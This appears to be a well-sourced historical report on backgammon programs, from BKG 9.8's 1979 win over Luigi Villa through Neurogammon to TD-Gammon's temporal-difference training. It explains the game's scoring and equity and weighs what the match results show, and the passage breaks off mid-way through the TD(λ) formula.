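# When backgammon programs passed the best human players, from BKG 9.8 in 1979 to the neural programs

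## The game, its scoring and the programs in order

Backgammon is a dice game for two players, older than chess by some estimates. People play it both for money and in tournaments. Computer scientists took it up in the 1970s. *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) describes how the program BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion in July 1979. Its creator, Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, was a former world correspondence chess champion. Programs comparable to the best players over a longer run came in the 1990s, after Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a program by having it play against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes that work. People still disagree about when programs passed the best humans, mostly because the dice decide so many games that a short series can make either side look stronger than it is.

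### A race with obstacles

The board has 24 narrow triangles, called points, and each side has 15 checkers. The two sides travel in opposite directions along the same track, each towards its own home board, the last six points of its journey. A player who has brought all 15 checkers home starts to take them off the board ("bearing off"), and the first to remove them all wins. Each side starts with 167 steps to cover.

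A player starts each turn by rolling two dice. In an example from Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*, a player who rolls a 5 and a 3 may move one checker five points and another three, or a single checker eight if it can land on an open point along the way. A player who rolls doubles plays each die twice, so 6-6 gives four sixes.

Two rules make backgammon more than a race. First, a checker alone on a point is a "blot", and an enemy checker that lands there hits it and sends it back to the far end of the track, so a checker hit close to home loses nearly a whole lap. Its owner must bring it in again before moving anything else. Second, two or more checkers on a point close it to the opponent. Several closed points in a row can hold an enemy checker for many turns, and no checker can jump six in a row because no die shows more than six.

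Much of the skill lies in balancing racing, blocking and the risk of leaving blots. A player who leads in the race usually wants to get past the opponent's checkers and run, while a player who trails needs contact and may leave blots on purpose to build a block. The right choice also depends on how much the player stands to lose, which varies from game to game.

### Stakes, matches and equity

An ordinary win earns one point. (The triangles on the board are also called points.) If the loser has not borne off any checkers, the win is a "gammon" and counts double. If the loser also still has a checker in the winner's home board or waiting to re-enter, the win is a "backgammon" and counts triple, but this is rare.

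The doubling cube multiplies the points won in a game. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. An opponent who declines loses the game at the old stake. An opponent who accepts plays on for twice as much and takes the cube, which gives them the right to make the next double. Good players seldom take the cube above 4, according to Berliner, but a gammon with the cube on 4 is worth eight points.

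In money play, the players agree on a stake per point, and the loser pays it for every point lost. Tournaments use match play, in which the first player to reach a set score wins, regardless of the margin. Anthon's manual describes a match to five points. White leads 4–1 after three games. Because White is one point short of the target, the Crawford rule forbids doubling in the next game. Black wins that game and then a two-point game to reach 4–4. White wins two points in the last game for a final score of 6–4, though the sixth point makes no difference. BKG's 7–1 in 1979 is also a match score.

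To compare plays, or players, one needs a common unit. Dahl (1995), in *Rollout Techniques*, defined the equity of a position, leaving the cube aside, as the average number of points one side wins from it when both sides play as well as possible. Fredrik Dahl wrote JellyFish, one of the first strong programs that the public could buy. Written out, his definition is

equity = (W₁ + 2W₂ + 3W₃) − (L₁ + 2L₂ + 3L₃),

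where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the chances of winning a single game, a gammon and a backgammon, and the L's are the chances of losing each. One side's equity is always the other's with the sign reversed. At a dollar a point, to borrow the illustration in GNU Backgammon's *Equities*, an equity of +0.4 is worth 40 cents on average.

In an internet discussion of JellyFish, in which Dahl was answering questions, Michael Zehr posted a small example that shows how to calculate equity and how the cube works. You have two checkers left, both on your two-point, and it is your roll. Your opponent has two checkers on the one-point and will certainly finish next turn. Of the 36 possible rolls, 26 take both your checkers off: the 25 without a 1, and 1-1, which gives you four ones to play. The other ten lose, so your equity is (26 − 10)/36, or about +0.44.

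Now suppose you double first. If your opponent accepts, you win and lose as often as before but for twice the stake, so your equity rises to +0.89. Your opponent should still accept, because declining loses a full point and playing on loses 0.89 on average. By the same reasoning, a player should accept a double with at least a 25 percent chance of winning, assuming no gammons and ignoring the value of owning the cube. Your opponent's chance here is 10 in 36, or 28 percent.

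Equity in this sense applies to money play and can mislead in a match. Zehr compared two positions. In the first, you win a gammon half the time and lose a single game otherwise. In the second, you win a single game three times in four and lose a single game otherwise. Both have an equity of +0.5, but when each side needs one more point to win the match, the first gives you a 50 percent chance of winning it and the second gives you 75 percent. A program built for money play therefore needs adjustment to play matches well.

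Points per game is the net score over a series divided by the number of games. This report gives it from the program's side, so a program that finishes 100 games ten points behind has scored −0.1. Zehr thought an edge of a tenth of a point per game was "a fairly wide gap in skills". Over 100 games that edge comes to ten points, not much more than the eight points won for a single gammon with the cube on 4.

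### Why looking far ahead does not work

Chess programs grew strong by searching moves and replies as deep as time allowed, then evaluating the positions they reached. Dice greatly increase the number of positions to search. Two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls (six doubles and 15 mixed pairs), and a player has on average about 20 legal ways to play each. Each ply, meaning one side's turn, therefore multiplies the number of positions by about 420. Berliner gave figures of "more than 400" for backgammon and about 35 for chess, and Tesauro gave 8 to 10 for checkers. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Backgammon* gives more than 800 for backgammon, which would require nearly 40 plays per roll, but the practical difficulty is the same with either figure.

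The player to move already knows the roll, so comparing the immediate choices takes only about 20 evaluations. Adding every roll and reply by the opponent brings the count to about 8,400. A third turn, or ply, raises it to 3.5 million, and a fourth to about 1.5 billion. A full six-ply tree in chess is about that size, and Berliner estimated in 1980 that a fast chess program could search to six plies in three minutes. A chess program can also skip the rest of a branch once it finds one strong reply that refutes a move. Backgammon rarely allows this, because the value of a play is an average over all the rolls that might follow, and one bad roll is seldom enough to reject it.

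Exact tables exist for some simple endings, but the full game has too many positions for a program to look up every answer. Tesauro cited an estimate of more than 10²⁰. GammOnLine (2000) noted that human players cannot prove a play correct by working through the variations either. They have to rely on judgement or play the position out many times and count the results, which is called a rollout.

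The evaluation function is the part of a program that turns a position into a number. BKG listed the legal plays for the roll, scored the position each would produce, and made the play with the highest score. Its function weighed such things as the safety of the checkers, the strength of the blockades and the lead in the race. With so little search to correct a bad score, the program's strength depended almost entirely on the quality of its evaluation function. A programmer can write this function by hand, as Berliner did, or use a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's outputs fit expert choices or the results of games.

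Programmers count look-ahead differently, so the same ply number can mean different depths. In Tesauro's papers, 1-ply means choosing among one's own plays without looking further, and 2-ply adds the opponent's next roll and reply. GNU Backgammon counts from zero, so in the comparison tables of *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, its "2-ply" setting looks exactly as far ahead as the "3-ply" settings of eXtreme Gammon, Snowie and BG-Blitz.

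### The human scale

Large tournaments have beginner, intermediate and championship divisions. Beginners know the rules and mostly treat the game as a race. Intermediates play common positions well but make mistakes in complicated ones. Experts can expect to do well in open competition. World-class players are the small group who win, or regularly come close to winning, the biggest events. A program crosses the human range when it goes from beginner level to above world-class level.

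Bill Robertie, who won the world title in 1983 and 1987, supplied figures for roughly converting skill levels into points per game against world-class opposition. As Tesauro reported them, weak intermediate play loses well over a point per game, and play on the border between strong intermediate and weak advanced loses 0.3 to 0.4. A player who loses 0.2 to 0.25 has a decent chance of winning local and regional open tournaments, and a strong master comes within a few hundredths of a point of the top. Robertie based these figures on his judgment of how well various programs played, so they are one expert's estimates rather than averages from human results. By these estimates, most of the range lies below −0.25, and the gap between a good tournament player and the very best is small enough for luck to hide it in any series of ordinary length.

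Players now tend to use a different measure, the error rate, which is the average equity a player loses per decision, as judged by a strong program. In the version described in Wikipedia's *eXtreme Gammon*, the top band, labelled world champion, covers average losses of up to 0.005 points per decision.

The title of world champion in backgammon goes to the winner of an annual tournament, first held in 1967 and played in Monte Carlo since 1979, in which several hundred players meet in matches over a few days. From 1979 to 1996, 17 different people won the 18 open titles, and only Robertie won twice. A champion is certainly a strong player who did well that week, but may not be the strongest in the world. Beating one is therefore weaker evidence that a program has passed the best human players than beating a chess champion, who has usually had to defeat the previous champion in a long match.

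### The programs and their dates

The year given for a backgammon program may be the year of its first paper, a contest, a test session or its release for sale. Berliner first reported on BKG in 1977, and version 9.8 played in Monte Carlo in 1979. Neurogammon, Tesauro's first notable neural-network program, won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a tournament between programs.

TD-Gammon, its successor, has no release date because IBM never sold it. The Gammon Press' *Software Review* (2017) places its development in the late 1980s, and IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* says the company announced it in 1992. Tesauro's own article is a better source, and it dates version 1.0's test games against leading players to late 1991 and version 2.0's public debut to 1992.

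Sources differ on whether JellyFish came out in 1994 or 1995. Pedersen (1995), in *Can JellyFish really play?*, asked a newsgroup about the program that January. John Bazigos, one of the program's testers, replied with a review that dates the first version on sale, Tutor 1.0, to December 1994. The Analyzer, which could also do rollouts, followed early in 1995. The newspaper columnist Bray (1995), in *Backgammon*, wrote in April that the Tutor had been released "earlier this year".

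Snowie, by Olivier Egger and Johannes Levermann, had been playing on an internet server for a couple of years when it went on sale in 1998 (Bray, 1998, *Backgammon*). The makers' account, which Silver (2006) copied to a mailing list in *The story of Snowie's AI*, also dates the release to 1998. According to that account, the first three versions used the same neural network, which matters for later comparisons, and a new one came only with Snowie 4 in October 2002.

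GNU Backgammon is free software written by volunteers, who registered the project on 17 November 1999, according to SourceForge's *GNU Backgammon* (1999). By February 2000 it had reached version 0.02, which Wong's manual, *GNU Backgammon* (2000), covers. Xavier Dufaure de Citres learned how to program a neural network by adapting that version for his playing site, he explained in a letter made public in Anthon's *Concerns about Gnu GPL and eXtreme Gammon* (2009). In 2003 he started again from scratch, without GNU Backgammon's code, and wrote eXtreme Gammon. It was supplying the site's computer opponents by about the beginning of 2004 but went on general release only in 2009. Members of 日本バックギャモン協会 (2009), the Japanese backgammon association, were discussing the trial version that June.

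| Program | Author | Year | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKG | Hans Berliner | 1977 (version 9.8: 1979) | Evaluation function written by hand |
| Neurogammon | Gerald Tesauro | 1989 | Neural network trained on experts' games |
| TD-Gammon | Gerald Tesauro | 1991 | Neural network trained by self-play |
| JellyFish | Fredrik Dahl | 1994 | Neural network trained by self-play |
| Snowie | Olivier Egger and Johannes Levermann | 1998 | Seven neural networks for different situations |
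| GNU Backgammon | Volunteers | 1999 | Neural networks |
| eXtreme Gammon | Xavier Dufaure de Citres | 2009 | Neural network |

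## One short match: BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa in 1979

Hans Berliner took up backgammon to study judgement, which he found hard to study in chess. A chess program can find a good move by searching even when its evaluation function is poor, so its programmer cannot easily tell whether a new function is better. Backgammon programs search so little that the effect of a new function shows directly in their play. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) dates the start of the project to 1974 and describes the method used by the version that played Luigi Villa in 1979.

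### What BKG measured

BKG reduced a position to a set of features, numbers that represent things a good player looks at. Berliner wrote them by hand, and some took several attempts. His technical report *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (1977) traces the history of one feature, the danger to blots. The first version treated every blot as equally exposed. The next ignored blots that no enemy checker could still reach. Berliner then took distance into account, which improved the play a great deal. An enemy checker three steps away, for example, hits with any roll containing a 3, with 2-1 or with 1-1, which makes 14 rolls out of 36. The final procedure, which took seven pages of code, also checked whether the points along the way were open and which hit the opponent would choose when one roll could reach several blots.

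BKG also began with a simple formula for blockades, the square of the length of the longest unbroken row of closed points. This rated seven points in a row above six, although no checker can jump six, and it ignored gaps and distance. Berliner replaced the formula with a table that listed, for every arrangement of closed points over the 12 points in front of a checker, how many of the 36 rolls the trapped side could play. Other tables covered the end of the game, when a player is taking off the last eight or fewer checkers. In one ending the tables gave an average of 2.739 further rolls after one play and 2.748 after another, and Berliner thought almost every human player would choose the slower one.

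BKG then combined the features into the score by which it ranked the legal plays:

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ

Each F is a feature, or some function of features, and each A is a weight. Until the end of 1976 the weights were constants. This was the program's main weakness, because a constant can only express how much a feature matters on average. For example, no single weight is right for leaving a blot on a point the player hopes to close next turn. The risk is worth taking early on, while the opponent's home board is weak, but not later. A player in a desperate position may have to take it anyway, and once the two sides have passed each other, the choice no longer matters.

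### The blemish effect

Berliner's first remedy was to sort positions into classes and give each class its own formula. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977) reported that the program then played significantly better but had trouble at the borders between classes. For example, it would keep a blockade when it should have broken the blockade to enter a race it was winning.

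He later printed a position that shows how this happens. Black has rolled 6-5 and can either run its two rearmost checkers past the enemy, which turns the game into a pure race, or move two other checkers and stay in contact. Suppose that running is the better play, and take some made-up scores. The formula for contact positions gives Black 30 for its blockade and subtracts 4 for the danger of a hit, for a total of 26. The formula for races gives Black 12 for its lead and nothing for a blockade, since there is nothing left to block. The program picks the higher score and stays in contact. It makes much the same comparison next turn and stays again, until an awkward roll breaks up its position and it has to run on worse terms.

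The two values differ so much because the formula changes all at once, when the position itself has changed only a little. Now let a weight A measure the degree of contact, falling gradually from 1 to 0 as the two sides pass each other, and use one formula throughout:

V = A × blockade + (1 − A) × race lead − danger

With only two checkers left to bring past, A might be 0.1. Staying is then worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 12 − 4 = 9.8. Running is worth 12 because it takes A to 0 and removes the danger, so the program runs.

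Berliner called the fault the blemish effect. If the value jumps at some boundary, a program will rush to cross when the far side looks better and delay crossing when it looks worse. In his chess example, a trade of rooks would turn a middle game into an endgame. White's king is tucked away safely, which helps in a middle game but hurts in an endgame, where the king should be near the centre. A program playing White with a sharp line between the two phases moves its rook away to avoid the trade, which only makes Black's rook stronger. Berliner suspected that the same fault explained why Arthur Samuel's checkers program had not improved when Samuel let features interact. Samuel had squeezed wide ranges of values into a few steps, and every step created a boundary of this kind.

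### Smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients

Weights that change with the position make the formula nonlinear, because one feature now multiplies another. Two features that each run from 0 to 50 give a product that runs from 0 to 2,500 and can outweigh all the other terms. A program may also make a product small in an unwelcome way. Berliner gave the example of an instruction to minimise suffering, defined as the intensity of pain times its duration. If the pain is severe and hard to relieve, the easiest way to follow the instruction is to reduce the duration to zero by recommending suicide.

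He therefore used multipliers that a single move can hardly alter, which he called application coefficients. They expressed such things as the stage of the game, how easy the win would be and how ready a side was to attack. Half a dozen or fewer seemed to be enough for a formula with dozens of features. Another method was to compute a multiplier once, from the position before the move, and use it for every candidate play, so that no play could score well merely by changing the multiplier.

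The method was called SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. Berliner wrote in his *Scientific American* article that BKG could weigh about 30 separate strategies in this way. In a given position some counted for nothing and others dominated, and the balance shifted gradually as the game went on. The exact shape of the transition seemed to matter very little as long as it was smooth.

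### Tests before Monte Carlo

Berliner compared BKG 8.0, the best version without SNAC, with versions 9.5 to 9.8, which had it.

| Test | BKG 8.0 | BKG 9.5–9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from an intermediate textbook | 45% | 66% |
| Share of points against the best commercial machine | 56% | 78% |
| Share of points against each other | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Matches against people | 0–2 | 3–1 |

The problem set probably understates the gain, because Berliner had used those same problems to adjust BKG 8.0 but tested version 9.7 on them without any tuning. The 78 percent comes from 100 games by version 9.5, which he considered much weaker than 9.7. He gave two figures for the contest between the old and new versions, 62.1 percent in his table of results and 61.1 percent in the text, and did not explain the difference. Both are large margins by his standards, since he called a 60 percent edge "quite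 extreme".

Besides SNAC, the later versions also contained some 15 to 20 percent more information about backgammon. Berliner thought this was far too little to account for the improvement, but he did not report testing the new information without SNAC.

When Berliner wrote his paper, BKG had played against people in only four organised events. In the spring of 1978, BKG 8.0 entered the Carnegie Mellon University championship and was eliminated after losing its first two matches. In May 1979, BKG 9.7 played in a small private tournament for intermediate players in Portola Valley, California, where it won two matches before losing to the eventual winner. This good result among intermediate players was the best evidence for the SNAC versions before BKG 9.8 played Villa in Monte Carlo in July. In October, BKG 9.8 won a single exhibition game against Barbara Glazer, who had won a strong invitational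 tournament in Chicago.

### The robot and the odds

The organisers in Monte Carlo wanted a novelty. In *Big fish*, Taki (1979) wrote in *The Spectator* that May that a robot would play the champion that summer, and that the prize was modest because people thought the robot too weak for the leading players. The robot, Gammonoid, was about three and a half feet tall and carried a screen. BKG chose the moves, running on a PDP-10 computer in Pittsburgh that was connected to the robot by satellite. At the opening ceremony, the orchestra played the theme from *Star Wars* and a spotlight lit the gap in the curtain where Gammonoid was to enter, but the robot got tangled in the cloth for five minutes.

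Berliner admitted that all this may have kept Villa from taking the program seriously at first. Players knew the commercial machines and had no reason to expect anything better. Journalists who tried BKG during the week before the match lost about 80 percent of their games, but few people had heard. Still, each side had put up $2,500, and the winner would take all $5,000.

The bookmakers were less dismissive, offering 3 to 2 against the program and 1 to 2 on Villa. Those odds imply chances of 40 percent and about 67 percent, which add up to more than 100 because they include the bookmakers' margin. Without the margin, the odds implied that BKG had about a 37 or 38 percent chance. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program's doubling, had guessed 35 to 40 percent, which Berliner thought too generous. Charles Leiserson, a Carnegie Mellon student who had worked on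 the project, told Henry Allen of the *Washington Post* that the team had expected a 20 percent chance.

### Five games

The seven-point match began at 11 p.m. on 15 July 1979. Villa rolled his own dice, and an assistant appointed by the tournament director rolled for BKG so that nobody could suspect the computer's rolls were rigged. Bishop (1979) reported in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* that Berliner worked the terminal. Magriel gave a commentary in a television room with 200 seats, many of them empty at the start.

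BKG doubled early in the first game and Villa accepted. Near the end, the program had to leave a blot, and it chose one that 13 rolls would hit over one that 11 would hit. The apparently safer play would have stranded two checkers on a distant point, and they would soon have had to break up, probably leaving another blot. Berliner had written separate terms for present and future risk, so the program could weigh one against the other without looking ahead. Villa missed, and BKG led 2–0.

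In the second game, BKG doubled just after Villa had hit a checker. BKG's position was only slightly better than his, but a good roll would have made it so strong that he could no longer accept a double. Villa declined and lost one point. The experts watching admired the double and thought he should have accepted it. Berliner later told Bishop that he had played the position out and agreed with them.

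Villa doubled in the third game, and BKG accepted, though the experts thought it should have declined. Villa was on his way to winning when a run of bad rolls forced him to leave a blot while he was taking his checkers off. BKG missed it. Two rolls later he had to leave another, which BKG hit, and its position became so strong that it could redouble and end the game. The score was now 5–0. Villa got one point back in the fourth game, when BKG declined an early double in what Berliner considered a close decision.

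The fifth game was the longest struggle. BKG played aggressively, had two checkers hit and fell back on a back game, in which a player holds two points deep in the opponent's home board and waits to hit a checker on its way home. The player also needs a strong home board to trap that checker, so large rolls hurt by forcing the other checkers forward too soon. BKG rolled 5-5 twice. Between those rolls it played a 5-1 boldly, loosening its position and leaving extra blots, and the experts applauded. Villa then doubled and BKG accepted, which made the game worth the two points BKG needed to win the match.

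### The disputed 2-2

A few moves after the second 5-5, BKG rolled 2-2. It moved three checkers from its 22-point to its 20-point and one from its 3-point to its 1-point. Moving the three checkers gave up one of the two points that make a back game, and from then on BKG was mainly trying to bring its checkers home.

Berliner cited the play as evidence that the program understood strategy. He argued that a back game is useless without a good home board, and BKG's was about to collapse. Running would probably lose only a doubled game, while staying risked losing a gammon. He reported that the professionals present widely approved of the play.

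Barclay Cooke, a leading player and writer who had competed in Monte Carlo that year, disagreed with BKG's move. Cooke (1980), in *The Computers*, wanted BKG to bring just one checker up from the 22-point and play the other three twos with checkers from its own 6-point. Berliner had rejected this play. It would have damaged BKG's home board but kept both defensive points and the hope of hitting a late shot. After the move BKG actually made, it was 35 pips behind with Villa to roll. (A pip is one step of one checker, and an average roll is worth about eight.) Cooke wrote that winning such a race was possible but hardly realistic, and he thought there was little real danger of a gammon while BKG held the 22-point.

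BKG led 5–1, so a win would end the match. An ordinary loss would leave it ahead at 5–3, while a gammon would make the score 5–5. BKG therefore had reason both to avoid a gammon and to improve its chance of winning the game, and the two men disagreed about how large each chance was. In a 1991 newsgroup discussion, Marty Storer sided with Cooke and called the play a blunder. He suspected that onlookers had praised it because the race then went BKG's way. None of the three offered a rollout, and modern software can judge such a position much better than anyone could at the time.

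Over the next 12 turns each, BKG rolled 31 more pips than Villa. Berliner gave the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 pips. The standard deviation of the difference between two sets of 12 rolls is therefore 4.3 × √24, or about 21 pips, so a player will gain 31 or more about one time in 14. BKG was still behind after this gain, with about a 20 percent chance of winning, but it rolled 6-6, took off its last four checkers and won the match 7–1.

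### Who played better

Allen reported that Villa blamed the dice and stamped his foot. Berliner told Villa that they both knew Villa was the better player, and Berliner still thought so after studying the games in Pittsburgh.

Berliner gave BKG the positions and rolls from the 80 moves in which Villa had a real choice, and it chose Villa's play 51 times. In the fourth game it would have made every one of Villa's moves. Of the 29 moves where they differed, Berliner judged BKG's choice clearly better once and clearly worse seven times. He left the other 21 undecided because he thought it would take better players than himself to settle them.

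He also found at least eight moves by the program that ranged from doubtful to plainly bad, out of 73 where it had a choice. Only one came when it could do real damage. He saw no serious error by Villa, which is slightly inconsistent with Villa wrongly declining the double.

Berliner was an intermediate player and said he was not fully qualified to judge. Storer thought a stronger analyst would have found more mistakes. Kit Woolsey and Kent Goulding, two of the leading American players, examined a couple of BKG's moves in *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon* (1982). They called it the best program at the time and thought it had played surprisingly well on the whole. But with a 4-2, for instance, it had made a tidy position, with an extra closed point and no blots, that would force it to give up one of its most important points if its next roll contained a 5 or a 6 but no 2. A good human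 player would have foreseen this and accepted an ugly position for a turn. SNAC let BKG estimate some future risks, as it did in the first game, but only those for which Berliner had written a term.

### What a 7–1 win was worth

Berliner did not claim that the match proved much about relative strength. In the journal paper he noted that it was an exhibition with no title at stake, and that backgammon players do not consider a seven-point match conclusive. He estimated that a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of winning such a match against a world-class opponent, and considerably less in a match to 25.

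The longer the match, the less likely the weaker player is to win. Suppose every game is worth one point and the weaker player wins 44 percent of them. That player will win a match to seven about one time in three, and a match to 25 about one time in five. A real match to seven takes fewer games than this suggests, because doubled games and gammons are worth more than one point, and Villa and BKG played only five.

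The win alone is weak evidence that BKG was as good as Villa. By the same estimate, an equal player would have won half of all such matches against him, and a good intermediate player would have won a third. A single win is therefore only one and a half times as likely for an equal player as for a good intermediate one. The wide margin adds less evidence than it seems to. Berliner conceded that BKG was lucky to win the third and fifth games, which brought it four of its seven points. If Villa had won both for the same stakes, he would have led 5–3.

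Berliner was more confident in his *Scientific American* article than in the journal. He wrote that the program "clearly emerged the victor" and had certainly earned its win, with nothing seriously wrong in its play. In the journal he had called its acceptance of Villa's double in the third game a serious error and counted two mistakes that could have hurt it badly. The magazine article omits the one-in-three estimate and his doubts about his own competence as a judge. He also wrote there that BKG beat the commercial machine 78 percent of the time, whereas the journal figure is a share of points, which can differ from the share of games won because of doubling. But he did include the 31-pip swing and the 20 percent chance before the last roll in the magazine article, and he told its readers that the dice had decided the outcome. *Backgammon is Hard* (Witter, 2021) still describes the 7–1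 win as a landmark without mentioning the part luck played.

Luck with the dice had also helped Villa win his title. Robertie (1980), in *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*, annotated parts of the final, a match to 25 between Villa and the American Jeff Westheimer. Villa fell behind 5–15 and was still losing 13–21 when the 21st game began. With the cube on 2, a gammon in that game would have given Westheimer the championship, and Robertie thought he should have gone all out for it at one point. Westheimer played too cautiously, made a second poor play under pressure, and then rolled what Robertie called "three nightmare numbers in a row". Villa won a gammon instead, for four points. Two games later he won another gammon, took the lead for the first time since the early stages, and went on to win 25–22. Villa was a fine player, and Robertie wrote that people regarded him as the best in Italy,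 but with a few different rolls in the 21st game, BKG would have faced Westheimer instead.

### How strong BKG was

Most people who knew the program rated it at about the same level. Leiserson called it advanced intermediate and said he could beat it more than half the time. Berliner described it in almost the same words in *Scientific American* and still thought he was slightly better than it. He had been "little more than a beginner" when he started writing the program.

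Tesauro reported that Robertie, years later, estimated that BKG would have scored between −0.3 and −0.4 points per game against world-class players, which is the border between intermediate and advanced play on Robertie's scale. At that rate BKG could expect to lose 30 to 40 points in 100 games, but only 1.5 to 2 points in five, no more than the value of one doubled game. Its six-point win over Villa is therefore compatible with the estimate, and the estimate fits better with everything else on record, including BKG's losses in ordinary tournaments.

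Robertie probably made this estimate without playing a new series against BKG. Taylor (1992), in *3 cheers! ....and a history question*, started a newsgroup discussion of the match, in which David Escoffery quoted an article that Robertie had just written about TD-Gammon. Robertie thought the new program "most likely" better than Berliner's, but said that the old one was no longer available for comparison. A few days earlier, though, Per Starback had posted the greeting of BKG 9.9 to the same discussion, from an old machine that still ran it. The greeting described the program as the "7-1 Conqueror of World Champion Luigi Villa".

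Tesauro also wrote, mistakenly, that the Villa match was BKG's only public appearance. The Portola Valley tournament was private, but the program had already competed in the university championship in 1978, and it played Glazer in an exhibition game three months after Monte Carlo.

By then Berliner was planning the next version. He wanted to collect many similar positions and adjust the formula until BKG handled them all correctly. He wrote in *Scientific American* that this work would be painstaking and better done automatically, but that he did not yet know how to automate it. Nearly a decade later, Tesauro and Sejnowski took up the problem in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989). They wrote that BKG had shown that a formula could capture much of what human experts know about backgammon, but not whether a program could learn such a formula for itself.

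## Training experiments: Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Berliner chose BKG's weights by hand, but a network can learn its weights from an expert's judgements. For *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987), Tesauro and Sejnowski collected 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll. Tesauro, a strong player, scored some of the legal plays from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best, and they trained a network to reproduce his scores.

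### Learning from an expert

The network took in 459 numbers, most of which described the position before and after a play. The rest were simple features such as the danger to blots. In the best version, these numbers passed through two layers of 24 hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The output unit combines the values from the last hidden layer into a score. Back-propagation, the training method, compares this score with the expert's, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

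Tesauro could not score every legal play, but leaving out the unscored ones would have excluded many kinds of play from the training. The program skipped them most of the time and otherwise gave them a random score between −65 and +35. The range was mostly negative because a play the expert had ignored was more likely to be bad than good. Positions from ordinary games also illustrated the same few principles repeatedly, so the database needed extra positions to illustrate the rarer ones.

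Early on, the network kept piling checkers onto points it already held because of how its inputs described the board. A single input unit represented both closing a point, which is often valuable, and changing the number of checkers on a point already closed, which usually is not. Training gave the unit a large weight because of the first meaning, so the network also overvalued the second. Tesauro and Sejnowski stopped the piling by giving each meaning its own unit.

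Tesauro and Sejnowski tested their networks against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. The best network won about 59 percent of the games. A network without hidden units won 50 percent, one trained without the random scores won 45 percent, and one without the ready-made features won 41 percent. Some of these networks also differed from the best one in size and length of training, so the comparisons give only a rough measure of each omission's effect. In another test, the network received the terms of Gammontool's evaluation function as its features and won 54 percent. This suggested that training could set the weights better than Gammontool's programmers had, but the margin of error was three points. Tesauro and Sejnowski thought repeating the test with BKG's features would be more convincing.

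Tesauro also played 20 games against a similar network and lost 9–11. He found that the network had blundered seriously in nine of the games but still won five of them. He would normally have expected it to win only one or two of those nine. He estimated that in the long run it would win 35 to 40 percent of games against experts or near-experts. Berliner had interpreted the Villa match similarly, but Tesauro was a stronger player and had four times as many games to study.

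### Neurogammon and the 1989 Olympiad

Neurogammon used separate networks for moves and for doubling (Tesauro, 1989, *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*). It learned from about 400 recorded games. A recorded game shows which play the expert chose, so training can teach the network to rank that play above the alternatives without anyone having to score them. The inputs again combined the raw board with a few hand-made features.

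The first Computer Olympiad took place in London from 9 to 15 August 1989, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *1st Computer Olympiad*. Six programs entered the backgammon event, and each met every other once. Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* gives these results:

| Program | Wins out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Neurogammon | 5 |
| Video Gammon | 3 |
| Saitek Backgammon | 3 |
| Mephisto Backgammon | 2 |
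| Backbrain | 2 |
| A.I. Backgammon | 0 |

Tesauro reported that no learning program had won a tournament before. Neurogammon's five wins out of five are fairly good but not conclusive evidence that it was the best of the six programs. If all six were equally strong, one would still win all five of its contests nearly one time in five. Luck or differences in style clearly affected the lower places, since Video Gammon beat Saitek, Saitek beat Backbrain, and Backbrain beat Video Gammon.

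The result did not show how Neurogammon compared with human players, because no people took part and the other programs were probably weak. Tesauro reported Robertie's estimates that most commercial programs lost well over a point per game against world-class players, and that the best before TD-Gammon lost 0.66. Both a good intermediate player and a world champion could have beaten such a field.

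Results against Gammontool allow a rough comparison between Neurogammon and human players. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro estimated that human beginners won about 40 percent of games against Gammontool, decent intermediates 60 percent and experts 75 percent. Neurogammon won 65 percent, which fits his description of it as a strong intermediate player. The human figures are round numbers, and he did not say how many players they were based on.

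### How TD-Gammon read a position

A network trained to copy an expert needs someone to provide the examples, and it also learns the expert's mistakes. Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of its own games instead.

In the first experiments, the network received only the raw board. Each of the 24 points had four input units for White's checkers and four for Black's, 192 in all. These distinguished a lone checker, or blot, from the two or more that close a point, and a pair from a larger stack. A few more units recorded the checkers waiting to re-enter, those already taken off and whose turn it was. No input encoded the danger of blots or the fact that six closed points in a row form a complete barrier.

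These inputs fed a single layer of hidden units, which fed the outputs. TD-Gammon's four outputs estimated the chances of an ordinary win for White, a gammon for White, an ordinary win for Black and a gammon for Black. Dahl's formula combines these estimates into White's equity, without the terms for backgammons, which Tesauro left out.

Like BKG, the program scored the position after each legal play and chose the play with the best score, and in training it did this for both sides. The weights were random at first, so the play was random too, and a game could last hundreds or even thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 to 60. The untrained networks won about 1 percent of games against Gammontool.

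TD-Gammon did not learn to double during training. Tesauro later added a theoretical formula from the 1970s that turned the network's estimates into decisions about the doubling cube.

### The TD(λ) rule

A game produces only one result, but it contains dozens of decisions. A program that has just lost cannot tell from the result which of its plays were at fault. Temporal difference learning, a method by Richard Sutton, supplies an error signal on every turn by comparing each estimate with the next one. If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low. The version Tesauro used, TD(λ), changes the weights by this formula:

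w[t+1] − w[t] = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k]

The sum runs over every position so far, from k = 1 to k = t. The symbols have these meanings:

- t counts the turns, with one step for each side's move.
- w[t] is the full set of weights at turn t.
- Y[t] is the network's output for the position at turn t. In the simplest case there is one output, White's chance of winning. With four outputs, the program works out a change for each and adds the four together.
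- α is the learning rate, a small number that limits the size of each change.
- ∇Y[k] is the gradient: for each weight, how fast the output for position k would rise if that weight increased.
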